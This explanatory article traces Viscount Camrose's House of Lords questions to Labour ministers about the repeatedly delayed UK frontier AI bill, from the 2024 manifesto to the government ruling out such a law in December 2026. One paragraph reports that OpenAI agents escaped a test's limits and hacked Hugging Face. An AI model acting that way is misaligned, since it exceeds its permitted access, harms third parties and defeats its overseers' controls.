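# Viscount Camrose and the delayed UK AI bill: his questions to Labour ministers in the House of Lords

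## What did Labour promise, and who was questioning it?

Viscount Camrose (Jonathan Berry) is a Conservative member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. He was the minister for artificial intelligence in the last Conservative government. After Labour won the general election of July 2024, his party went into opposition, and he questioned Labour ministers about a law Labour had promised during the campaign. This AI bill would have put legal duties on the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which only a handful of companies build. Labour had not introduced the bill by December 2026.

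### The policy Labour inherited

The Conservatives had chosen not to legislate. In March 2023 they set out their policy in a White Paper (a document in which ministers explain what they plan to do), the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. As the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) summarised it, there would be no single AI regulator. The bodies that already oversaw data protection, competition, finance, communications and workplace safety would each deal with AI in their own field, guided by five principles:

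- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Under this scheme, the financial regulator would oversee a bank's lending model. The principles had no statutory force, so a regulator could give one of them little weight without breaking the law. Ministers expected to add a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, though the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2023) described this as unlikely within two or three years. In February 2024, after consulting on the White Paper, the government confirmed that it would keep this approach for now and pass no new AI law, according to the law blog Data Protection Report.

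A general-purpose model fits awkwardly into such a scheme because it belongs to no single sector. The Conservatives relied on voluntary commitments from the companies that build the most powerful ones. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, closed an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 by announcing that governments and companies had agreed on safety checks for new models before release. His government also announced an AI Safety Institute to study the models' capabilities and risks. *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (Lloyd, 2023) reports that, at the same press conference, Sunak accepted that "binding" rules would probably be necessary one day but argued that it was quicker for now to do without them. The parties were therefore closer than their language suggested, since both expected a law on frontier AI at some point, though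 Labour said it wanted one urgently.

### From test data to a line in the King's Speech

Labour made the first version of its promise as the summit ended. Companies would have to report to the government before training a model above a certain capability level, and to carry out safety tests under independent oversight. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" for declining to hurry.

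In February 2024 Kyle announced the proposal that attracted most attention. "We will move from a voluntary code to a statutory code," he told the BBC. Developers would have to hand over their test data and tell officials what they were testing for. The trade publication Computing, in *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*, said this would give a legal footing to the Bletchley agreement, under which Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others had so far only agreed to co-operate on testing. Kyle cited social media, where he thought legislators and regulators had acted too late to protect young people. With the test results, the AI Safety Institute could reassure the public that somebody independent was looking at the most advanced work. Tim Wright, a technology lawyer at Fladgate, told Computing that the plans were laudable at first sight but needed a lot more work to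 avoid discouraging investment in the UK.

Kyle repeated and extended the proposal at London Tech Week on 12 June 2024, three weeks before the election. Davies (2024), in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*, reported him as saying that Labour would keep the AI Safety Institute and "put it on a statutory footing". The institute was then part of a government department and had no Act of Parliament behind it, so a later minister could have closed it or changed its purpose without asking Parliament. Kyle also said that Labour did not want to disrupt the voluntary code. The law would require the leading laboratories to release their safety data and would otherwise write into statute the standards they had already accepted. This was a modest form of regulation, and Kyle's remarks did not include a power for the government to stop a model's release.

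The Labour Party's manifesto, *Change* (2024), gives the subject only half a sentence, in a passage headed "Driving innovation". It promises "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the other half of the sentence promises a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The sentence before it is about a new Regulatory Innovation Office, which was to help regulators speed up approvals. The manifesto does not mention Kyle's test data, the reporting threshold or the statutory institute. It makes clear whom Labour meant to regulate and that the rules would be compulsory, but not what the companies would have to do.

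Labour's first King's Speech followed on 17 July, less than two weeks after the election. The monarch reads this speech to open a session of Parliament, but the government writes it to list the laws it plans. In *The King's Speech 2024*, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" the developers of the most powerful AI models.

The wording is weaker than the manifesto's in two ways. "Binding regulation" had become "appropriate legislation", and the government undertook only to seek to establish it. In the official text, the names of planned bills appear in square brackets after the measures they belong to, such as "[Employment Rights Bill]" after the sentence on employment. The AI sentence has no bracket, but this is weak evidence that no AI bill was planned, since a plan to restrict junk food advertising has none either. The background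 notes that the Prime Minister's Office issued on the same day, also titled *The King's Speech 2024*, are stronger evidence. Their contents page lists the bills, down to one on the legal status of the Red Cross, and none of them concerns frontier AI. In his introduction to the notes, Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, said only that he hoped to "harness the power of artificial intelligence as we look to strengthen safety frameworks".

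The law firm Osborne Clarke told its clients that the King's Speech contained no AI bill, although the press had expected one. Reuters, in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024), reported that the government had stopped short of proposing any specific law. The Institute for Government pointed out in *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?* that a government may introduce bills it left out of the speech, so an AI bill was still possible. But the think tank also counted 40 bills in the speech and its accompanying notes, the most since 2005, and an AI bill would have to compete with them for parliamentary time.

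### What the bill was to contain

The first full description came two weeks later in the House of Lords, when Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, asked on 30 July 2024 what plans the government had to regulate AI. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), answered for the department. Her opening answer, in Hansard (2024), the official report of what members say in Parliament, has three parts.

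Labour promised a bill that would place "targeted requirements" on the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. The bill would also put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing, with a permanent remit to improve the safety of AI. The government would "consult publicly on the details of the proposals" before bringing the bill to Parliament.

Jones presented all this "as set out in the King's Speech", but the King had not mentioned the institute or a consultation. Kyle, who now ran the department, had set out the plan for the institute in June. Jones was also firmer than the King, saying "we will establish legislation" without his "seek to". In a written answer the next day, published as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she returned to the manifesto's language and promised "binding regulations". So at the end of July 2024, the government's position in the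 Lords was that it would introduce a narrow bill after a public consultation.

Jones gave no date for the consultation or the bill, did not say how the government would decide which companies were in scope, and did not mention test data, which had been central to Kyle's proposal in February. Outsiders could at least watch for the consultation, since by her account the bill could not appear until the government had published proposals and asked for views on them.

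The rest of the exchange made the bill's scope even less clear. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted the bill to include safeguards on live facial recognition by the police and businesses. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, raised payment for musicians and writers whose work AI companies use, and Lord Evans of Weardale, who sits with no party, asked about the use of AI in official decisions. None of these questions was about the few companies at the frontier of AI, but Jones did not rule out any of the topics. She said facial recognition would come up when the government prepared the legislation, the creative industries when it consulted, and official decisions when peers debated the draft. Yet in the same exchange she described the bill as "highly targeted" and concerned with the safety risks of the most powerful models. A bill that narrow could hardly settle copyright and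 policing as well, so her answers left peers free to expect either a narrow bill or a broad one.

When asked about AI at work, Jones referred to a different bill, a planned law on digital information and smart data which, unlike the AI bill, was on the King's Speech list. It later became the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The two are easy to confuse because peers used the data bill to argue about AI.

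### Camrose and the ministers opposite

Camrose had served sixteen months in government before that exchange. UK Parliament's *Viscount Camrose*, his official career page, lists him as a junior minister at DSIT from 7 March 2023 to 5 July 2024. He was responsible for AI and intellectual property, and had spoken for the White Paper policy in the Lords. The same page dates his next post, shadow minister for science, innovation and technology, from 1 September 2024. A shadow minister speaks officially for the opposition on one department's business and sits on the front bench, the row of seats facing the ministers.

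The September date is slightly misleading, because Camrose was already doing the job in July. He questioned Jones on 30 July, and in her reply she welcomed him "to his new role". The formal appointment seems to have come a month later.

He sat in the Lords as a hereditary peer, and the same King's Speech proposed a bill to remove hereditary peers. The bill passed, and his membership ended on 29 April 2026. He returned that June with a life peerage, as Baron Berry.

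Three ministers answered Camrose on the AI bill: first Jones, then Lord Vallance, and later Baroness Lloyd. Vallance, who outranked Jones as minister of state at DSIT, had been Government Chief Scientific Adviser under the Conservatives, Camrose's party. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he reminded peers that he had carried out a review for the previous government that dealt with intellectual property in AI models.

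### How an oral question works

Most of these exchanges took place at question time, which opens business in the Lords from Monday to Thursday. Peers put four questions a day to the government, according to UK Parliament's guide. The peer who tabled the question asks it as published, and a minister gives a prepared reply. That peer may then ask one follow-up, known as a supplementary, after which other members may ask their own.

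Under the standing order in UK Parliament's *Oral questions* (2025), follow-up questions, known as supplementaries, must keep to the subject of the original question, and there may be no debate. In December 2021 the House dropped the speakers' lists it had used during the pandemic, and its leader explained that supplementaries would rotate around the House (Hansard, 2021). A front-bench spokesman such as Camrose can normally count on a turn, but he gets only one. If the minister avoids his question, he has to hope that another peer will return to it or wait for another day.

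Peers often make the minister's task easier by making a speech instead of asking a question. In May 2026 the government's chief whip, who manages its business in the Lords, told them they could do a minister "no greater favour" (Hansard, *Arrangement of Business*, 2026). A follow-up with two questions in it helps almost as much, since the minister can choose which one to answer.

In the exchange of 30 July 2024, Camrose asked the fifth of the six follow-up questions, and Lord Hannett of Everton, a Labour peer with an interest in employment, asked the last. Hannett asked Jones to say more about regulation "and the timeline, if possible", and also asked whether she was worried about job losses. Jones spoke about workers whom computers had dismissed, sometimes wrongly, and about the data bill that might protect them, but she did not mention the timeline.

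## What did Camrose ask about the bill in 2024 and 2025, and what was he told?

Between July 2024 and November 2025, Camrose questioned ministers about AI regulation at seven question times and in one longer debate. He asked about the timing of the AI bill on three of those eight occasions, in February, April and June 2025. Four of his other questions were about rules outside the UK and one was about digital identity, so ministers could answer them without committing themselves on the bill. He was usually following up on a subject someone else had chosen, and Lord Holmes, who wants a general law on AI, tabled the original question at five of the seven question times.

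### Investment, international bodies and companies that move

Camrose began on 30 July 2024 by asking ministers what they made of the "enormous difference" between AI investment in the UK and in the countries subject to the EU's AI Act, a single law that covers AI across the economy. He had noted the government's argument that more AI-specific regulation would bring more AI investment. He also asked about Meta, which he said had just paused some of its AI training because parts of the Act were cumbersome and unclear.

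According to Hansard, Jones said Camrose was right to raise the comparison, but she did not discuss Meta or the investment gap, or defend the argument he had attributed to the government. She contrasted the EU's comprehensive law with the narrow bill the government wanted, and promised to work closely with the EU, the US and other allies. She could have replied that his comparison proved little. The first parts of the EU Act took effect only in February 2025, so investment before July 2024 could reflect at most what investors expected of it.

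On 15 October peers discussed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Camrose listed some of the international bodies working on AI safety, among them the UN, UNESCO, the G7 and the G20. He argued that they would succeed only if somebody co-ordinated them, and asked what the government was doing about it. According to Hansard, Vallance replied that ministers were "in active discussion with all those partners", but he named no specific steps.

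Vallance then turned to the bill, which Camrose had not mentioned. "As we consider an AI Act", he said, the government would work with the US and others and apply the law only to the "limited number of companies at the very forefront of AI". The looser word "consider" on the 15th probably did not signal a weaker commitment to legislate, because two days later Vallance again said that the government "will establish legislation".

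On 17 October, Camrose raised a real difficulty with the bill by distinguishing rules on developing AI from rules on using it. A country can regulate how its own banks or hospitals use a model, wherever the developer is. Rules on development are easier to escape, because the most advanced systems have global supply chains and a developer can move the work to a country with rules it prefers. Labour's bill was aimed at developers, so if Camrose was right, it might send some of their work abroad without making the models any safer. He asked whether the government agreed that rules on development would have to be global, and how its plans reflected that.

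"This will be global; there is no question about it," Vallance replied, according to Hansard. He said rules in different regions would need some "interoperability", so that they could work together. He said he believed the US was developing regulation along similar lines to the UK, and called the EU the most regulated place in the world for AI. The government would work out the details in consultation "over the next months", he said.

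Vallance's reply dealt with only the first half of the question. He did not say what would stop a developer from leaving, or whether the bill would cover models built abroad and sold in the UK. Compatible rules save a company the cost of complying twice, but they give it no reason to stay if another country has no rules. Lord Hannan of Kingsclere, another Conservative, was nevertheless delighted with the reply, which he took as a sign that Britain would use its freedom from EU law.

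### Asking whether there was a plan

Camrose next pressed a minister on the bill at question time in February 2025. Before then, on 13 December 2024, he spoke in a debate on a private member's bill about the algorithms that public authorities use. He asked how those authorities could keep up with the technology and how the government would build public trust. Jones (2025) replied on 6 January in a letter, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*. She answered his points in turn and wrote at some length about the register in which departments publish details of their algorithms, but did not mention the AI bill.

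A week later the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which contained 50 recommendations for developing and using AI. Peers discussed it on 16 January, an obvious occasion for the opposition to ask about regulation, but Lord Markham, rather than Camrose, opened for the Conservatives. In *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan Debate* (2025), republished from Hansard by the website Parallel Parliament, Markham credits Camrose with an £800 million commitment to a supercomputer when Camrose was a minister.

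On 10 February Holmes asked what AI laws the government planned for 2025. After questions from four other peers, mostly about copyright, Camrose said Labour had promised an AI bill "in opposition and in government" but still said very little about what it would do. He thought the uncertainty was hurting AI laboratories and their customers, copyright holders and civil society groups, who all needed to know more about the bill's scope, timing and intentions. He asked what Vallance could say "here and now" to reassure peers "that there is actually a plan".

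Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces Vallance's answer, which began, "As the noble Viscount says, this is an urgent matter." Camrose had complained of uncertainty but had not used the word "urgent". Vallance mentioned the AI summit then under way in Paris and said that the government remained committed to legislation, was still refining its proposals and looked forward to "engaging extensively in due course". He said nothing about scope or timing, although in October he had expected to consult over the next few months. On the bill's intentions, he said only that the approach should be effective and "future-proofed".

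A minute later, Vallance gave part of the answer Camrose had wanted. Lord Patel, who sits with no party, asked which areas of AI existing regulators did not already cover, and Vallance told him that the gap was the control of frontier models. Vallance could therefore describe the bill's scope, and the form of the two questions may explain why he told Patel and not Camrose. Patel asked for one fact, while Camrose had asked for reassurance about several things at once, which a minister can give by repeating a commitment.

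Camrose asked a more precise question on 29 April, when Holmes asked whether the government would introduce cross-sector AI legislation that year. Camrose noted that Vallance had again said he was committed to a law, said that the uncertainty was a real challenge for everybody affected, and asked Vallance to "flesh out, in some small way, the scope, timing and purpose" of it. Vallance chose to address the scope (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He said the bill would leave out anything existing regulators could handle, as well as assurance tools, the methods for checking that an AI system is fit for use, which the government would develop separately. It would look at "artificial general intelligence", a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and at new cutting-edge systems whose effects cut across many fields.

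This was the most informative answer that Camrose received about the bill in these exchanges. Jones had defined the bill in 2024 by the companies it would cover, whereas Vallance now defined it by a kind of technology, artificial general intelligence. People disagree about what counts as artificial general intelligence, so a developer could not have told from his answer whether the bill would apply to its current models. He did not say what the law would require of anyone, and he described its purpose only in his opening remark that it would allow the country to enjoy the benefits of AI safely. He also gave Camrose no date, although he had told Holmes a few minutes earlier that a consultation would begin "later this year".

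### Two delayed bills

In May and June 2025 Camrose complained several times about delay and uncertainty, but mostly over the Data (Use and Access) Bill rather than the AI bill. The data bill was then going back and forth between the two Houses because Baroness Kidron, who sits with no party, and her supporters wanted it to make AI developers disclose the copyright works they trained on, and the government refused. Camrose's remark on 11 June that "the continued delay to this Bill" was hurting all sides, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), referred to the data bill. A week earlier, according to the same source, he regretted that the copyright dispute was holding up unrelated measures on digital verification and smart data, which his own party had first proposed in government.

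Camrose mentioned the AI bill in one sentence of his speech of 11 June. He noted "in passing" that it was "very disappointing to read" that the bill would be at least a year late, which he had read in a newspaper. Four days earlier, the Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025) had reported that ministers now planned a larger bill that would also deal with copyright.

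Jones neither confirmed nor denied the delay. While answering another peer, she said that the government was "looking at the case for more comprehensive AI legislation". In July 2024 she had said that it would establish legislation, so her new wording left open the possibility that it would not.

Two days later Camrose asked her directly about the AI bill, during a debate on a Lords Communications and Digital Committee report about why British AI and creative technology companies struggle to grow. He spoke last for the opposition, and Parallel Parliament's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2025) contains the whole speech. He welcomed Labour's decision to keep the principles-based approach to regulation that his own government had taken. He ended with three groups of questions, the second about the bill.

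Camrose said that the Labour manifesto had pledged an AI regulation bill and that the King's Speech had repeated the commitment. In fact, neither text had named a bill. He cited a Guardian report that the bill would not now appear until the next session of Parliament, and asked Jones to confirm the delay and explain the reasons for it. He also asked whether the bill's scope had "broadened or otherwise changed" and whether she shared his concern about the uncertainty.

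This was the plainest of his questions to ministers about the bill, and Jones had far more time to answer it than a minister has at question time. She spoke for about twenty minutes, covering pension funds, supercomputers, drones, public procurement and London Tech Week. She told peers that the government recognised "the importance of getting the regulatory framework right", especially on copyright, but she did not mention the AI bill. At the end she offered to write to peers whose points she had missed.

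Camrose had said that he would be happy with written answers, and a letter arrived on 24 June. In *Letter to Viscount Camrose*, Jones (2025) gave what she called "a substantive response" to his first and third questions, on tax relief for research in the creative industries and on digital assets. She did not answer his second question, on the bill. She had also left it unanswered in the debate, but many peers had spoken and she had a long speech to get through. The omission from the letter is harder to excuse, because whoever drafted it had evidently gone back to what Camrose asked. Perhaps the government had not yet settled the answer, or did not want to discuss a bill meant for a later session. Ministers often decline to discuss such bills, and Lloyd gave that reason in November.

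### After the delay

On 21 July Holmes asked when the government would publish its consultation and when it expected to introduce a bill. Vallance replied that the government was preparing a consultation and would update Parliament in due course. Camrose asked about the EU again rather than put his June question, which Jones had still not answered, to Vallance. He said that more than 150 major EU businesses had written to the European Commission on 3 July, asking it to pause the AI Act because the law was rigid, complex and bad for competitiveness. He asked what the government thought of their objections, and whether it was still as keen on close alignment with the EU as Labour had been in opposition.

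In Parallel Parliament (2025), Vallance said that the UK had taken "a rather different approach" from the EU, regulating largely through existing regulators, while the EU had put everything in one place. He said the government would look carefully at features of the EU's Act, some of which he thought the EU wanted to change. He did not say whether he agreed with the businesses, and he gave no direct answer on alignment. He then returned to the consultation, which Camrose had not asked about, and said that "if we rush the consultation, we will get this wrong". He thought that, with time, the UK could end up with the best regulation in the field.

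Vallance's answer bears on what Camrose had asked Jones five weeks earlier. He said, "We are now looking at an AI Bill that would go across," and earlier that afternoon he had spoken of "a more widespread AI Bill". These remarks, the Guardian's report and Jones's phrase about "more comprehensive" legislation suggest that the bill had grown since 2024. They do not settle the matter, because in April Vallance had also talked about AI that cuts across fields, and he meant only the frontier systems that the bill was always supposed to cover.

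By 17 November Baroness Lloyd of Effra was answering for the department, and Jones was asking a question from the Labour benches. Holmes asked for the dates of the consultation and the bill, and Lloyd said she could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill". Camrose thought the national digital identity system, which the government had announced in September, would have profound implications for the safe use of AI, particularly agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision). He asked whether the consultation on AI legislation would explicitly cover how AI systems interact with digital identity and, if not, whether Lloyd could commit to including it.

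Camrose had asked a yes-or-no question, but in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) Lloyd replies that digital identity would help people to use public services and would prevent illegal working, and that a public consultation on it would open within weeks. She said she would "take back his specific question on the coverage of the consultation coming up". It is unclear which consultation she meant, because Camrose had asked about the one on AI legislation but she had just been talking about the one on digital identity. Camrose had also assumed that there would be a consultation on AI legislation, though a few minutes earlier Lloyd had promised only to keep Parliament informed about "any consultations".

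Camrose stopped asking about dates at question time after April. A simple explanation is that Holmes had already asked for them in the tabled questions in July and November without getting any, and Camrose would have used his single turn to get the same reply. He could have asked in writing, but it seems he did not. Parallel Parliament lists six written questions from him to DSIT between September 2024 and July 2025, on the space workforce, a research unit, cybersecurity and the public sector's dependence on foreign software.

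Camrose's interest in AI also went beyond the bill. During a question on the government's AI plan on 5 June 2025, two days before the Guardian's report, he asked whether ministers were realistic about how hard it would be to transform the Civil Service (Parallel Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2025). UK Parliament records also show that he attended question times on AI in public services that May and on AI and Civil Service productivity in September.

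A written question about the bill would probably have gained Camrose little. In June 2025 another peer asked in writing for the consultation's start date. Vallance replied in Hansard on 2 July that it would start "later this year", the same answer he had given Holmes in April.

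## How was the bill postponed, and what became of it?

Ministers had said since July 2024 that a public consultation would come before the bill. In October 2024 Vallance told peers that the consultation was about to begin. By January 2026 the government had still not published it, and ministers had stopped promising to do so.

### The consultation that did not come

On 17 October 2024, Viscount Colville of Culross, who sits with no party, asked how British AI companies would keep in line with the EU's stricter rules. According to Hansard, Vallance replied that the government was starting an "extensive consultation process" in the coming months. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative, feared that rules for the most powerful models would shut out smaller competitors. Vallance defended the bill, telling her that even Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said that week that companies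 needed guard-rails and some certainty to grow. He added, "It is not right to leave nothing as these models progress."

No consultation opened in those months. In April 2025, and again at the start of July, Vallance said he expected it "later this year", and on 21 July he said the government was preparing it. Lord Clement-Jones asked why ministers were not moving faster. He quoted Kyle, who had said in February that state-sponsored hackers were already using AI to write malicious code and that criminals were using deepfakes to impersonate officials. Vallance agreed that the issue was urgent but said it would be "very wrong to try to rush this", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a website that republishes Hansard. As evidence of government action, he cited three pieces of legislation that do not deal with the safety of frontier models: the Online Safety Act (which the Conservatives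 had passed in 2023), the Data (Use and Access) Act and the Crime and Policing Bill.

Another peer told Vallance that Google and other companies had agreed at Bletchley not to release a frontier model without a safety card explaining how they had tested it, but that Google had released Gemini 2.5 without one in March 2025. The peer asked whether this strengthened the case for putting testing on a statutory basis. Vallance talked about the work of the AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) but did not say whether testing should become compulsory.

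Ministers still said they wanted a law. The PoliticsHome opinion article *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes Vallance as saying that summer that "we remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation". The article expressed hope that Liz Kendall, who took over DSIT from Kyle in September 2025, would do better. But in November Lloyd would not confirm the timing of any bill, and the year ended without a consultation.

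In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to regulate superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Clement-Jones read out the manifesto's promise of "binding regulation" and said that, 18 months later, peers had seen neither the consultation nor a draft of the bill. Lloyd did not dispute this. According to Parallel Parliament, she said existing regulators were already acting, citing guidance on data protection and a scheme for trying out AI medical devices. She said she would keep peers informed "should and when we bring forward a consultation ahead of any potential legislation".

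Her examples did not address what Labour had promised. Eleven months earlier, Vallance had told Lord Patel that these regulators did not cover frontier models. Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, gave a similar answer to hers in April. An MP or peer had asked in writing about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He replied in Hansard that "the vast majority of AI systems" should face regulation at the point of use. Labour had proposed the AI bill only for systems outside that majority.

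The King opened a new session of Parliament on 13 May 2026. The Guardian had reported in June 2025 that the delayed bill was due in this session. The government instead prioritised the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it had carried over from the previous session, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *UK the King’s Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026). That bill tightens the security rules for operators of critical infrastructure, according to MLex's *UK cybersecurity reform imposing tighter rules to feature in new legislative agenda* (2026).

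When peers returned to AI legislation on 16 July, the minister offered them not an AI bill but a "regulation for growth Bill", meant to make regulation in general more helpful to economic growth. The peer who had tabled the question pointed out that the AI Security Institute had no power to make companies engage with it, and asked when regulation would come. According to Hansard, the minister replied that "we will legislate where we need to". When Lord Holmes suggested that an AI bill would give everyone more clarity, the minister said that the government would always look for gaps in the law and would "act if we need to". Ministers would no longer say that an AI law was needed, though they had been sure of it in 2024 while remaining vague about the timing.

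### Why the bill was late

Ministers explained very little of this. Vallance's wish not to rush might justify a few more months of drafting, but the government had published no proposals in the first nine months. Lloyd's refusal to "speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions" does not explain why the bill was late.

Copyright is a better explanation for the delay from mid-2025. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers wanted a larger bill that also covered copyright, and Lloyd came close to confirming a link in November. Clement-Jones asked her whether the talks then starting between ministers, peers and the creative and technology industries would be meaningless without a bill the following year. Lloyd replied, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, that it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" before the talks had finished. In March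 2026 the government acknowledged that neither the creative industries nor the technology industry supported its earlier proposals, and in July the minister was still promising to take the work forward "over the summer and beyond".

A bill that had to settle copyright therefore could not advance. But safety testing and copyright are separate problems, and the government could have returned to the narrow bill Jones had described in 2024. It did not, which suggests the delay also had another cause.

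The United States is the most likely reason for the delay. In October 2024 Vallance believed that the US was developing rules similar to Britain's. Three weeks later Donald Trump was elected president, and on his first day in office he revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were holding the bill back to align with the new administration. Vallance and Lloyd did not give peers this reason, but their later answers are consistent with it. In November 2025 Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, praised the UK for avoiding a law like the EU's AI Act, which he said had contributed to a 20% fall in the number of AI companies being formed there. Lloyd called this "an extremely good point". She did not mention that her own government had promised a law, though Vallance probably would have a year earlier.

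### A new prime minister and no DSIT

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026. In July his government abolished DSIT, the department that had promised the AI bill but not produced it. Narayan became minister for AI and attended cabinet, in a post now split between the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Vallance became chair of an AI taskforce that reports to the prime minister, and Lloyd became cyber minister.

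In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the hack on 4 September. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough or was considering "additional statutory requirements".

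Narayan had already partly answered this. Paul Sandle of Reuters reported on 3 August that Narayan would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing before release no longer protected the public well enough. In the following weeks, the government rejected a legal "kill switch" for dangerous AI because blocking a model inside Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). But a spokesperson then said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", as Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee on business and technology, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions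 under consideration".

A few days later, at the Labour Party conference, he sounded much less open. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he claimed the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

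The copyright argument is weak even as law. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer may train a model on material that it owns or has licensed, and one that uses other people's work without permission risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban. The argument also applies only to training in the UK. When Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it dropped its training claim because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Almost all frontier models come from abroad and people in Britain still use them, so a shortage of British data centres does not protect anyone from those models.

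### What the government did in October

On 12 October Narayan announced a package of measures on AI risk. He said in a speech that "we will legislate wherever necessary", but nothing he announced that day put a new legal duty on an AI company. His official statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, shows what the government had committed itself to on each measure.

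Some of it was practical work by the government. In two pilot programmes, officials had used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, and Narayan extended the programme. The AI Security Institute was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but it was doing so with the companies' agreement. Officials were still working out how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and planned to "explore" how British hardware expertise could help check developers' claims about their systems.

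Only the passage on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill concerned legislation, and there the government was "considering" changes, such as a way for organisations to report near misses involving AI. The bill will create legal duties mainly for operators of services such as energy, health and drinking water, and for their regulators. Narayan's appeal to the AI companies, printed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), was "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks.

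In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the AI Security Institute to the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that expertise matters as much as law. That is a fair point, but the comparison weakens the case for his policy, because the inspectors had an Act of Parliament to enforce and the institute has none. He also said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. One sentence of Labour's manifesto had promised both such a ban and rules for frontier developers, and Labour had by then acted only on the ban.

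The government went further a week later, on 19 October, when it tabled an amendment to the cyber bill on security incidents involving AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government learn how such incidents happen and prevent others. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted it much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Smith is right, the clause would allow the kind of compulsory testing that Labour had talked about in 2024, though through a bill on cyber security. Companies would probably have no new duties straight away because, according to Telecompaper, secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and a consultation with industry would have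 to follow.

### The rejection of a frontier AI law

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had opened its own inquiry on 13 October, taking evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from the companies. "We cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control," Byrne said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November and identified ten gaps in the UK's protection against AI risks. They include the lack of statutory powers to gain access to models, the lack of safety evidence before release, and the lack of any power to stop a dangerous system. Kyle's proposals before the 2024 election were aimed at the first two of these.

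Burnham seemed to move towards the committee on 30 November. He told MPs that the AI Security Institute had just written to warn him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister sets out four principles:

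- people must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong
- developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks
- AI should serve the public good, and developers should keep powerful models away from bad actors

Several of these would make sensible clauses in an AI bill, but Burnham did not promise a domestic law. He presented them as "the start of a conversation about global guardrails", which he hoped to pursue when Britain took over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

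Six days later, on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out an AI law. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he told the BBC it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. His main reason, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026), was that Britain would be worse off if it took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". Reynolds also said that making independent testing before release a legal duty would be counter-productive. In August Narayan had treated compulsory rules as something the government might need if voluntary testing failed. Reynolds objected to Britain making such rules on its own, which is hard to reconcile with a manifesto that promised binding regulation and did not make it depend on other countries.

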